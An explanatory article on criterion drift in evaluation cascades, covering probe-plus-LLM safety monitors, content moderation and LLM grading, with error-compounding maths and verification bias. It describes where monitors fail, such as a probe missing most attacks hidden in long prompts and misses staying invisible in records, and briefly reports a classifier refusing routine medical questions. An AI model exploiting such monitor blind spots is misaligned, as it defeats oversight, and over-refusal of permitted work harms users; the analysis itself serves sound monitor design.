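# Criterion drift between the stages of language model evaluation cascades

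## How evaluation cascades work and how their criteria come apart

An evaluation cascade is a chain of evaluators in which each stage decides which items the next stage will examine. The items may be answers from a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), posts on a social network, or the actions of a software agent. The first stage is fast and cheap to run, such as a keyword list, a small classifier, or a probe (a very small model that takes a larger model's internal activations as input). Later stages use slower, more capable evaluators, often a language model and sometimes a person. Chatbot companies use cascades to detect misuse, platforms use them to moderate posts, and researchers use them to grade and train models.

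Criterion drift is a difference in the standards that the stages of a cascade apply, though all the stages should serve one purpose. It matters because the last and best evaluator can judge only what the earlier ones pass on, so a mismatch in an early stage can decide an item's outcome before a competent evaluator examines it.

### Why evaluation comes in stages

The main reason to use a cascade is cost. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that running a second model of similar ability over every exchange could double the price of a service. A probe adds almost no cost because it reads activations that the monitored model has already computed. The Google DeepMind group trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and sent uncertain cases to a language model. When that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a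 lower overall error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the inference cost, though the uncertainty ranges overlap at most settings.

Delay also matters when a user is waiting for an answer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that reasons through a written policy before it classifies a text. OpenAI's internal version is too slow and compute-intensive to run on everything, so smaller, faster classifiers select what it examines. Safety reasoning still took as much as 16% of total compute in some launches.

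Human reviewers are scarcer still. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI already did half of Meta's content review by June 2026. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays later accounts from the Guardian in which employees described remaining teams with two-thirds or half of their former staff. Meta disputes that its moderation is dysfunctional and cites tests in which its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people. Either way, Meta now relies more on the automated stages of review.

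Cascades are older than language models. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones used one to find faces in photographs. Quick tests discarded most of each picture, so the slower tests ran only on the patches that passed.

### Gates and confidence cascades

Cascades come in two layouts. In a gate, a stage passes on only the items it flags. OpenAI describes one in the 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for GPT-6 Astra. Fast classifiers check whether a message touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, the message goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Messages that no classifier flags get no further check from this system.

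A false alarm at the front of a gate leads to only one extra check, since the reasoner can still clear the message, but a miss is final. Designers therefore want the front stage to have high recall, the share of target items that a stage catches. The false-negative rate is the share it misses, so the two add up to 100%. The false-positive rate is measured on harmless items instead, as the share that the stage wrongly flags. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their main experiments missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, so its recall on those attacks was 74%. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, a rate that would produce 7,000 false alarms on a million harmless prompts.

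In a confidence cascade, the first judge handles items it can classify with high confidence, whether positive or negative, and defers the rest. The Google DeepMind version applies two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, to a probe's score. The cascade returns "harmless" if the score is at or below τ₁ and "attack" if it is at or above τ₂. The language model runs only when the score falls between the thresholds, and its verdict is then final. Widening the band between the thresholds sends more items to the language model, which is more expensive to run.

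The same layout can be used for grading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, describes a version in which a small model scores every candidate answer in about ten milliseconds and forwards only the uncertain ones to a full language model judge. Its designers reported savings of 70–80% with less than 2% loss of accuracy. The savings depend on the small model's accuracy. If it performs near chance and its confidence scores are well calibrated, it will forward 90–100% of items, which saves little or nothing.

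A confidence cascade therefore leaves more decisions to the first stage than a gate does. Later stages don't review the first stage's confident verdicts, whether "yes" or "no", so its confident errors stay in the results.

The choice of thresholds is also part of the standard. Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds by minimising a weighted error, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks. The language model at the next stage used a fixed prompt with no such weighting. The selected probe wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless lookalikes and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14%, although both had the same target.

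### Judges, rubrics and reward signals

A language model judge is a language model instructed to grade something, usually with a rubric. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria with descriptions of the levels of performance. The judge gives one overall score under a holistic rubric. Under an analytic rubric, it scores each criterion separately, and a formula combines the results. In the simplest case, with yes-or-no criteria and positive weights, the score is Σwᵢvᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. If accuracy has weight 3 and politeness weight 1, an accurate but rude answer scores 0.75.

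Such scores can also guide training. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, using the judge's score as the reward. Rao and Callison-Burch use rubric scores this way. Often the reward comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Reward models can also be part of a cascade. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues (2025) that sends a reward model's uncertain comparisons to a stronger language model judge. The model being trained then adapts to whatever the combined signal actually rewards.

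A judge may reward something other than what its rubric describes. A stage's operative criterion is the standard its verdicts reflect, and outsiders can often observe only that. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports a possible gap between a described criterion and an operative one. Anthropic describes the biology and chemistry classifier on its Claude Fable 5 model as a filter for dual-use content that could help malicious actors. In the study, however, the refused requests were routine diagnoses of inherited metabolic disease and board-exam questions for medical students. The researchers could not tell whether the classifier's operative criterion is far broader than its description or some undocumented safeguard caused the refusals.

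Rubrics can make a judge less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment in which naively generated rubrics lowered the accuracy of a GPT-4o judge on a standard test from 55.6% to 42.9%.

### Criterion drift and execution error

Criterion drift is a difference between the criteria actually applied by stages that should serve the same purpose. The difference may exist from the start or develop later. An execution error, by contrast, is a verdict that is wrong by the stage's own criterion. For example, a judge whose criterion is "reject any answer with an arithmetic slip" makes an execution error when it overlooks a slip. A more careful judge would avoid that error but would not remove criterion drift, because each stage can apply its own criterion perfectly even when the criteria disagree.

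An example from mathematics grading shows how to distinguish a judge that misses a mistake from one that penalizes it too lightly. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares language model judges with expert graders on students' solutions. In two of the cases it examines closely, the judge identified the student's key mistake but still awarded too many points. The experts insisted on the milestones that the rubric required, while the judge was lenient toward a plausible line of work or a correct final answer. Two cases cannot establish how common this is, but in both, a failure to notice the mistake does not explain the high score.

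It is not always clear whether a stage is making errors or applying a different criterion. In the Google DeepMind tests, one probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of attacks embedded in very long prompts, while a similar probe with long prompts in its training data missed about 1%. Nobody had written a rule exempting long prompts, but the first probe's verdicts had much the same effect as such a rule. Whether this counts as an error or a different criterion hardly affects the outcome of a cascade, because a second run of the same probe would miss the same attacks. The distinction does affect how to fix the problem, since adding long prompts to the training data greatly reduced the misses and a clearer rubric would not have helped.

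### Four sources of drift

Some criterion drift is deliberate. OpenAI's monitor first checks a request's topic, then whether it is harmful. The first stage flags a student's question about how viruses enter cells because it is about biology, and the second stage clears it as harmless. This difference does no damage as long as the first stage recognizes every harmful request as on topic, but that stage might miss a dangerous request worded as a cooking question.

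Drift can also come from differences between the written rubrics, which can be found by comparing them. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which presents a multilingual moderation classifier, maps other systems' categories to its own. BeaverTails's misinformation category has no counterpart in LionGuard 2, and neither does another system's category for promoting extremist content. The BeaverTails category "hate speech, offensive language" is mapped to "insults", although LionGuard 2 has a separate category for hate. A cascade that combined the two schemes would therefore start with mismatched criteria.

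However, two judges can apply the same rubric with different standards. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash the same 931 criteria for grading three AI research assistants. The judges agreed on 78.5% of individual verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash scored all three systems higher, giving OpenAI's assistant an average of 0.77 where Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.62. Both judges ranked the systems in the same order, so a researcher who wanted only a ranking might not notice the difference. But if the pass mark were 0.7, OpenAI's assistant would pass with Gemini 3 Flash as judge and fail with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

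One cause is a gap in the rubric. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer that left out a particular citation. All three human examiners and all three language model judges noticed the omission. The grading regulation does not cover such answers, so one examiner put it in a low band, two put it in a high band, and the three models chose the middle. A rubric can also leave the verdict open when its criteria conflict and it does not rank them. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), judges often picked a winner anyway. All 577 stable picks that the rubric did not support went to the side that met more criteria, even though the test expressly banned that tiebreak.

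The grading procedure can also shift the standard. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a study of exams conducted by chatbot, the researchers re-graded 40 attempts with another model under the same rubric and grading rules. Only 35% of the grades matched exactly. The original grader had given the top grade to 20 attempts, and the new one gave it to 2. When the researchers repeated the exercise with the original model, they found that the gap came from the way of grading, not from the change of model. The deployed grader had built up its grade turn by turn during the conversation, while the re-grading was done on the whole transcript at once. The same difference exists in a cascade whose front stage scores messages as they arrive and whose later stage reviews complete conversations.

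Finally, one stage's criteria may change before another's. A traditional classifier learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, and has to be retrained when the policy changes. OpenAI's reasoner receives the policy as text along with each item, so the company can update the reasoner sooner. If a platform bans a new kind of post, the reasoner can apply the ban the same day, but the classifier in front of it still selects posts under the old policy and may not send it any of the newly banned ones.

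The literature has no settled name for this problem between stages. The closest term is "criteria drift", which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) use in *Who Validates the Validators?* for a narrower problem, in which people revise their criteria while grading because the outputs they read change their idea of what to look for. This happens within a single grader, but it can cause criterion drift in a cascade if an automated stage keeps the grader's earlier standard. "Silent value completion", from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, is also related, but it concerns one judge filling the gaps in one rubric.

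### One post, three correct verdicts

Suppose a health platform wants to remove medical advice that could lead to serious injury. A member writes: "I stopped my blood thinner ten days before having a tooth out and hardly bled. If you're having one out, do the same." Stopping a blood thinner without a doctor's agreement can cause a stroke, so the platform would clearly want to remove this post.

The first stage is a small classifier that checks only whether the post is about health. It is, so the post moves to a language model judge, whose rubric is whether a reader who followed the post could come to serious harm. The judge finds that one could and sends the post to the queue for medical misinformation. There a human reviewer applies a third rubric, which is to remove false statements about medicine and leave personal experience alone. The post contains no false statement, because the writer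 did stop the drug and did bleed very little, and "do the same" is a recommendation, which is neither true nor false. The reviewer therefore leaves the post up.

Each evaluator applied its rubric correctly, but the cascade as a whole removes only posts that are about health, dangerous to follow *and* false. Nobody at the platform chose that rule, which resulted from combining three rubrics that each looked reasonable alone.

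The last two stages might apply different criteria even if both were given the same instruction, "remove dangerous medical advice". The language model could count a personal story that ends with a recommendation as advice, while the reviewer could regard it as a story.

The platform's records show that the language model flagged a post and a human cleared it, which looks like a false positive. If engineers retrain the model on the reviewers' decisions, it will learn to let such posts through. If the platform had instead tested for falsehood second and harm last, the post would have stopped at the second stage. The evaluator with the right criterion would never have received it, so the records would contain no disagreement.

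## How errors combine across stages: the theory

The health platform kept a dangerous post online even though all three of its stages judged correctly. Probability theory can show how large such losses may become and how they differ from those due to ordinary mistakes.

In a chain of gates, the cascade catches a violation only if every stage flags it. With two gates,

recall = P(stage 1 flags | violation) × P(stage 2 flags | violation, stage 1 flagged),

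where the bar means "given". If stage 1 flags 80 of 100 violations and stage 2 flags 72 of those 80, recall is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The formula holds whatever the reason for the misses. Since the second factor is at most 1, the whole cascade can't have a higher recall than its first stage.

The second factor is stage 2's recall on the violations that stage 1 flagged. A developer who tests stage 2 separately measures its recall on all violations instead. Multiplying the stages' separately measured recalls gives the cascade's recall only if the stages are independent, meaning that stage 2 is equally likely to flag a violation whether or not stage 1 flagged it.

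Doctors face the same problem when they order a second test only after a positive first one. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives data on 1,309 patients who took a stool test for hidden blood twice, ten of whom had bowel cancer. The first test was positive for nine of the ten and the second for eight. If the tests were independent, we would expect both to be positive for 72% of the patients with cancer, but both were positive for 80%, because all eight were among the nine. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but the 1,299 patients without cancer show the same pattern more strongly. The first test gave 129 false alarms and the second gave 111. If the tests were independent, about 11 patients would have had two false alarms, but 63 did.

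The correction for dependence is a covariance, which measures how much two results vary together. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, gives the formulas for two tests in series. The combined recall is the product of the two tests' recalls plus the covariance of their results among diseased animals. The combined false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates plus the covariance of their results among healthy animals.

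### What the compounding formula measures

A common formula for errors in a chain is 1 − (1 − e)^k, the probability that at least one of k independent judges errs if each errs with probability e. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to three language model judges that check a hospital discharge summary for factual accuracy, medication safety and clear communication. If each judge is 85% accurate, about four in ten summaries would receive at least one wrong verdict (1 − 0.85³ = 0.39).

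This figure is reasonable for three judges that check three different things, but it is not the error rate of a chain of gates that all look for the same violation. In such a chain, a violation is lost if any stage misses it, so the formula gives the share of violations missed, 39%. But a harmless item ends up flagged only if all three stages wrongly flag it, which happens in 0.15³ of cases, or about 0.3%, if the errors are independent.

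Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts are violations. A single stage that errs 15% of the time in both directions misses 150 violations and wrongly flags 14,850 harmless posts. Three such stages in a row miss 386 violations and wrongly flag about 334 harmless posts. The chain makes far fewer errors in total but misses more than twice as many violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. A single "compound error rate" obscures this tradeoff because it counts both kinds of error together.

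This affects the advice Li and colleagues draw from the formula. They recommend at most three judges in a healthcare pipeline and propose a maximum error of 30% even for low-risk uses. Three judges at 85% accuracy would already exceed that limit. A shorter chain of gates would miss less but raise more false alarms. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations, and none of the 49 studies they reviewed had measured how errors build up across judges.

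### Correlated errors

Similar judges tend to fail on similar items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that, in one set of cascades, the fallback judge often repeated the cheap judge's most confident errors.

In a gate chain, correlation between the stages' errors reduces misses but increases false alarms. If the stages miss the same violations, the chain loses fewer of them overall. If they wrongly flag the same harmless items, the later stages do not clear the earlier ones' false alarms. Fanshawe and colleagues state this rule for two tests that must both be positive. Li and colleagues write that correlation increases the compound error, but their equation shows a decrease, from 39% to about 19% at a correlation of 0.6. A decrease is correct for misses, but the equation is only approximate. At a correlation of 1 it gives 6%, whereas three identical judges would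 miss the same 15% that one does.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, offers a fuller model. Each item has its own probability of getting a wrong verdict from a gate, and these probabilities vary from item to item. The wider they vary, the more the gates' errors coincide. For three gates that each miss 15% of violations and wrongly flag 15% of harmless items, the model gives these rates:

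| Correlation between gates | Violations missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 3.3% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |

A moderate correlation of 0.3 thus lowers the misses by about a quarter and multiplies the false alarms by ten.

Han's main example is software that returns an answer only if several checks all accept it. Returning a wrong answer corresponds to a false alarm in moderation, since both require every stage to err in the same direction. In the example, half of the original answers are wrong, and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, five of them would leave 0.24% of the returned answers wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times as many. At that correlation, the first check stops 70% of the wrong answers, but the second stops only 49% of those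 that remain, and the fifth only 26%. Wrong answers that reach the fifth check have passed four others, so they are mostly of a kind that these checks handle badly.

If some wrong answers pass every check, extra checks of the same type can't remove them. If 10% of wrong answers are like this and half of the original answers are wrong, about 9% of the returned answers will still be wrong however many checks there are.

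More checks can make the result worse if they also reject some correct answers. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of returned answers that are correct rises to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after twenty. By then the checks have rejected most of the correct answers, while the wrong answers that nearly always pass remain. A calculation that assumes independence would give a share close to 100%.

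Han tested the model only on simulated data. The model also treats the gates as interchangeable, an assumption that fits repeated runs of one judge better than a small classifier followed by a large model. Developers can estimate the correlation by running a judge only twice on items whose correct verdict they know. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per item gave an estimate of 0.27. Estimating how many errors always pass takes far more runs, because it is hard to tell from five verdicts whether an error passes every time or 97% of the time.

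Correlation can also be negative. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of two COVID-19 tests. A PCR test detects the virus itself, while an antibody test detects the immune response, which can take weeks to develop. By then the infection may have cleared and the PCR test may be negative. A rule that required both tests to be positive would miss many people who had caught the virus, even if both tests worked perfectly. Using both tests to answer the single question of who has been infected is a case of criterion drift, because they detect different things.

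### Two perfect judges

To isolate the effect of criterion drift, suppose there are 100 violations and two judges that make no execution errors. The first judge's criterion covers 80 of the violations and the second's covers 90. As in any chain of gates, the cascade catches only the violations that both criteria cover.

The number of violations the cascade catches depends on which 10 the second criterion leaves out. If all 10 are among the 20 that the first judge has already cleared, the cascade still catches 80. If all 10 are among the 80 that the first judge flagged, it catches 70. The two coverage figures therefore show only that the cascade catches between 70 and 80, and narrowing that range requires finding out which violations each criterion leaves out.

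If two criteria cover shares a and b of the violations, the cascade catches at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. The lower limit drops fast with more stages, because each stage can miss different violations. Five judges that apply their criteria without error, each covering 90% of violations, together catch between 50% and 90%.

Each judge is 100% accurate by its own rubric. Of 100 violations, the first judge flags 80 and clears 20. The second receives those 80, flags between 70 and 80 of them, and clears the rest. Both follow their criteria correctly, so an engineer who audits each stage against its own instructions will find nothing to correct, even though the cascade misses between 20 and 30 violations.

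Multiplying the coverage figures gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which lies within the range but assumes that the gaps in the two sets of criteria are independent, which they seldom are. Two teams that write their rubrics from the same list of past cases may leave out the same things, which would bring recall closer to 80%. If each team assumes that the other has dealt with the awkward cases, they will leave out different things and recall will be closer to 70%.

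Real judges also make execution errors. Suppose that both criteria cover the same 75 violations, and that each judge independently overlooks 5% of what its criterion covers. The cascade then catches 75 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 68. Flawless judges would catch the other 7 but would still miss the 25 violations outside the shared criterion. A better model would therefore recover less than a quarter of the roughly 32 violations this cascade misses.

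### A score made from two standards

In a confidence cascade, only one judge's verdict counts for each item. Each item therefore has to satisfy only that judge's criterion, and the final score mixes verdicts made under different criteria.

Suppose the judges grade answers from AI systems. The first judge is lenient and passes 80% of answers. The second is strict and passes 60%. If the first judge escalates a share q of the answers, the system's score is

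(1 − q) × 80% + q × 60%.

Now suppose two systems are equally good, in that each judge alone would give both systems the same score. The first judge escalates 20% of one system's answers and 50% of the other's, perhaps because the second system writes in a style that is rare in the judge's training data. The first system scores 76% and the second 70%, a gap caused entirely by the difference in escalation rates.

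The gap is also large enough to reverse a ranking. If the second system were three points better according to both judges, it would score 73% and still rank below the first. A single system's score can also change over time while its answers stay the same. If a developer widens the band of uncertain scores so that escalation rises from 20% to 50%, the system's score will drop by six points.

This calculation assumes that the first judge passes 80% of the answers it keeps and the second passes 60% of those it receives, however answers are routed. In practice, the escalated answers are likely to be the borderline ones. Whichever answers are escalated, the score equals the first judge's pass rate on *all* answers, minus q times the difference between the two judges' pass rates on the *escalated* answers. If both judges would pass the same share of the escalated answers, mixing the judges does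 not distort the score, however much they disagree elsewhere. If the second judge's pass rate on the escalated answers is 40 points lower than the first's, instead of 20, the two systems score 72% and 60%.

The larger difference may be more realistic. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites work by Brocai and Becker on ranking texts, in which disagreement was concentrated on pairs of similar quality. This limits the harm when a single judge does the ranking, because mistakes about close pairs matter little. But a confidence cascade is likely to escalate those same pairs, so the judge changes on the pairs where the judges differ most.

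### When to escalate

Escalating whenever the first judge is unsure takes no account of whether the second judge would do any better. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for two models. Let p₁ be the probability that the first model is right about an item, p₂ the probability that the second is right, and c the cost of running the second, expressed in errors. Keeping the item carries an expected cost of 1 − p₁. Escalating it carries an expected cost of 1 − p₂ + c. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when

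p₂ − p₁ > c.

Suppose c is 0.05, so running the second judge is worthwhile only if it prevents more than one error in 20 runs. On one item, the first judge is 55% likely to be right and the second 58%. The gain is only 0.03, so the first judge should keep the item. On another item, the first judge is 75% likely to be right and the second 97%. The gain is 0.22, so the first judge should escalate it. A rule based only on the first judge's confidence gets the order wrong, because it escalates the 55% item before the 75% one.

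Confidence alone is enough if ranking items by p₁ gives the same order as ranking them by p₁ − p₂. The two orders match when the second model is equally reliable on every item, for example because it is always right. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which confidence alone can fail, and tested each on image classifiers.

The first is a specialist second model. In the experiment, a small general classifier could pass pictures to a larger one trained on all the dog pictures in a standard collection and a varying share of the other pictures. When the larger model was trained on all the other pictures too, using the small model's confidence alone worked about as well as comparing both models' confidence. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the confidence rule sent it pictures without dogs, which it handled badly, and comparing the two models gave clearly better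 accuracy.

Noisy labels cause a different failure. The researchers gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of 100 classes. The first model was unsure about pictures from these classes and escalated them, but the second model did no better, so the extra computation was wasted. A grading cascade would have the same problem with answers for which its rubric doesn't determine a right verdict. The first judge may be unsure about these answers and escalate them, but a stronger judge couldn't grade them any more accurately.

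In the last situation, the data shifts between training and testing. Both models were trained on a collection in which some classes had 500 pictures and others only 50, then tested on a balanced set. The larger model did better on the rare classes, and a rule that had learned this did better than one that used confidence alone.

Such a rule has to predict p₂ without running the second model, or the cascade saves no computation. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a very small network to do this using only the first model's output probabilities. It helped in all three situations, but it could also overfit, doing well on its training data and poorly on new pictures. If the first model's output doesn't help predict the second model's errors, the learned rule is no better than plain confidence. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) extends this approach with an estimate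 of the large model's confidence, made before that model runs, to look for items that the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right.

The earlier paper *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (Trapeznikov, Saligrama and Castañón, 2012) showed the same principle for systems such as airport screening, where each stage adds a more expensive sensor. A stage should classify an item only if its confidence exceeds 1 minus the expected loss from passing the item on, which includes the errors later stages will make. If that loss is 0.2, the stage should classify the item only when its confidence is above 80%. Because this loss differs between items, the threshold should too. In a simulation where the two stages measured complementary things, a fixed confidence threshold did significantly worse than a rule that took the second stage into account.

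All these results assume that every item has one correct label, which is the target for both models. Under criterion drift, the first judge's confidence refers to its own criterion. A classifier that still follows a platform's old policy may label a newly banned kind of post acceptable with 99% confidence, and under the old policy that label is right. Under the new policy its chance of being right is close to zero, while an updated second judge might be right 95% of the time. The optimal rule would escalate nearly every such post, but the confidence rule would escalate none. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe this kind of data shift, in which the correct labels for items change, but their experiment changed only how common each class was. A learned rule can correct for the shift only if its training labels follow the new policy.

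Escalating more items therefore does not always raise accuracy. In cascades that look for false statements in AI output, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that accuracy peaked at 20–30% escalation for three types of error and fell with any escalation for another.

### When different criteria help

The stages of a gate cascade can use different criteria without losing recall if the first stage flags everything the second would flag. The final verdicts are then the same as if the second stage had judged every item, and only the cost changes. HIV testing works in roughly this way. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on diagnosing neglected tropical diseases, describes a highly sensitive first test that picks up nearly everyone who might be infected, followed by a second test that rarely gives a false positive and confirms the true cases.

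Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are violations. A broad first stage flags 99 of them along with 990 harmless posts, so the second stage examines 1,089 posts instead of 10,000. The cascade misses the remaining violation because the second stage never examines it. If a narrower first stage flagged only 80 of the violations, even a perfect second stage could catch no more than 80. Trapeznikov and colleagues note that broad early stages suit problems with rare targets.

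Differences between stages can also protect harmless items from removal. If the first stage wrongly flags medical jokes and the second wrongly flags medical textbooks, a chain that requires both flags will remove neither. Han recommends this variety, which designers can get by using a different model family or source of evidence for each stage. But variety also lowers recall because the stages miss different violations, so the ideal pair would differ only in which harmless items they wrongly flag.

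How many violations are caught also depends on how the judges are arranged. The two perfect judges whose criteria covered 80 and 90 of 100 violations caught between 70 and 80 as a chain. If they run in parallel, with both examining every post and the platform removing whatever *either* flags, they catch between 90 and 100. The chain does worst, catching 70, when the two criteria leave out entirely different violations, and in that case the parallel pair catches all 100. However, the parallel setup requires the platform to run both judges on every post and accept the false alarms of both.

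## What an early stage hides from later measurement

The calculations so far assumed a known number of violations. The operator of a real cascade does not know that number, because only items flagged by the first stage receive careful verdicts. The operator can use these verdicts to calculate precision, the share of flagged items that turn out to be violations, but not recall, the share of all violations that were flagged, because nobody has examined the unflagged items.

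Suppose the first stage of a moderation cascade flags 25,000 of 1,000,000 posts, and careful reviewers confirm 5,000 of these as violations. The first stage's precision is 20%. The platform's records contain only those 5,000 violations, all of which the first stage flagged, so recall calculated from the records is 100% no matter how many violations the first stage missed.

Routine monitoring has the same gap. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that a safety classifier's block rate does not change when the classifier misses harmful material, because the missed material counts as ordinary traffic. If a classifier starts to miss violations it used to catch, the number of confirmed violations falls, which could look like an improvement in users' behaviour.

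### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors give a definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose screening test was positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%.

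Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that scales the biopsy results in each group up to the group's full size. If 50 of the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans have the disease, then about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans do. If 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans have it, then about 50 of all 400 with normal scans do. The scan therefore found about 67 of 117 cases, so the correction lowers recall from 91% to 57%. It also lowers the false-positive rate from 42% to 9%.

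*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision needs no such correction if the scan result alone determines who has a biopsy. A cascade's records can therefore give a sound figure for precision even when their figure for recall is meaningless.

The correction assumes that, within each group, patients who had a biopsy resemble those who did not. This assumption fails if, among patients with normal scans, doctors biopsied those with worrying symptoms. It also fails for a platform that examines unflagged posts only when users report them, since reported posts are not a random sample of unflagged posts.

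Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on one or two patients. In the example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the 40 with normal scans would raise the corrected recall from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers describe a real study that reported a corrected recall of 100% for a human papillomavirus test after finding no missed cases. Finding one missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

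Decision researchers study a related problem called selective labels, a term from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). A court can learn whether a defendant would fail to appear for trial only if a judge releases them on bail. Keeping a defendant in jail prevents the outcome that would show whether the decision was right.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a company that wanted to know whether a model could make better decisions about small loans than its loan officers. When the model rejected someone whom an officer had approved, repayment data showed which of them was right. When the model approved someone whom an officer had rejected, there was no loan, so there was no repayment data. Without further assumptions, the company could only calculate a range for the model's performance,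 and the range widens as such cases become more common.

The same asymmetry arises when a platform tests a replacement for its first stage on old records. Only posts that the old filter flagged have labels, so the platform can check the new filter's decisions to clear those posts but not its decisions to flag others. The old filter therefore has a recall of 100% on these records, and no replacement can score higher, even one that would find every violation the old filter missed.

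Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Their contraction method starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, whose cases provide the most outcomes. The researchers use the model to select more of these defendants to detain until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, then compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to appear with how many of that judge's do. In a cascade, a platform could run a very broad filter on a random part of its traffic and use the resulting labels to test narrower filters.

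Platforms have one advantage over courts and lenders because an unflagged post still exists, so someone can go back and read it. Blocking a software agent's action is more like refusing a loan, because the consequences the action would have had never occur.

Reviewing only some of the unflagged items can still give an upper limit on recall. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) shows this with reports on basketball referees. After close games, the NBA reviews every call from the last two minutes, but only those non-calls that its reviewers consider important. Reports on 223 games list 591 correctly called fouls and 170 missed ones, so the referees called at most 78% of fouls. If the reports list only 60% of the missed fouls, the true share would be 68%. The reports give no useful lower limit. Similarly, a platform that learns about missed violations from complaints can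 use them to calculate an upper limit on its recall, but its true recall could be far lower.

### How selection distorts training

In recommender systems, missing labels also affect how the early stage learns. An online shop may use a small "pre-ranking" model to score thousands of products and pass a few hundred to a larger ranking model, which chooses the handful a customer sees. Engineers often train both models on customers' clicks, which exist only for items the shop displayed.

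Gu and Sheng (2022), in *On Ranking Consistency of Pre-ranking Stage*, examined this problem in the advertising system of a large Chinese shopping platform. The pre-ranking and ranking models predicted similar distributions of click rates for the ads that users saw. Their predictions differed sharply across the much larger set of candidates, so engineers who compared the models only on displayed ads would have seen little sign of the problem.

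To measure the mismatch, the researchers sent copies of user requests to a separate system in which the ranking model could score every candidate. The pre-ranking model had kept only 64.1% of the ads that the ranking model would have chosen from the full set. When the researchers trained the pre-ranking model on the ranking model's scores, including scores for ads that users had never seen, this share rose to 79.7%. The calibration error, which measures the gap between the two models' predicted click rates, fell from 0.307 to 0.032. In live tests, the click rate rose by 6.7% and revenue per thousand views by 5.5%.

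Part of the mismatch came from a difference in criteria. Both stages ranked ads by predicted clicks multiplied by the advertiser's bid, but the pre-ranking stage used the original bid and the ranking stage used the platform's adjusted bid. Switching the pre-ranking stage to the adjusted bids alone raised the share from 64.1% to 85.9%. Giving it the ranking model's click predictions with the original bids raised the share to 95.6%.

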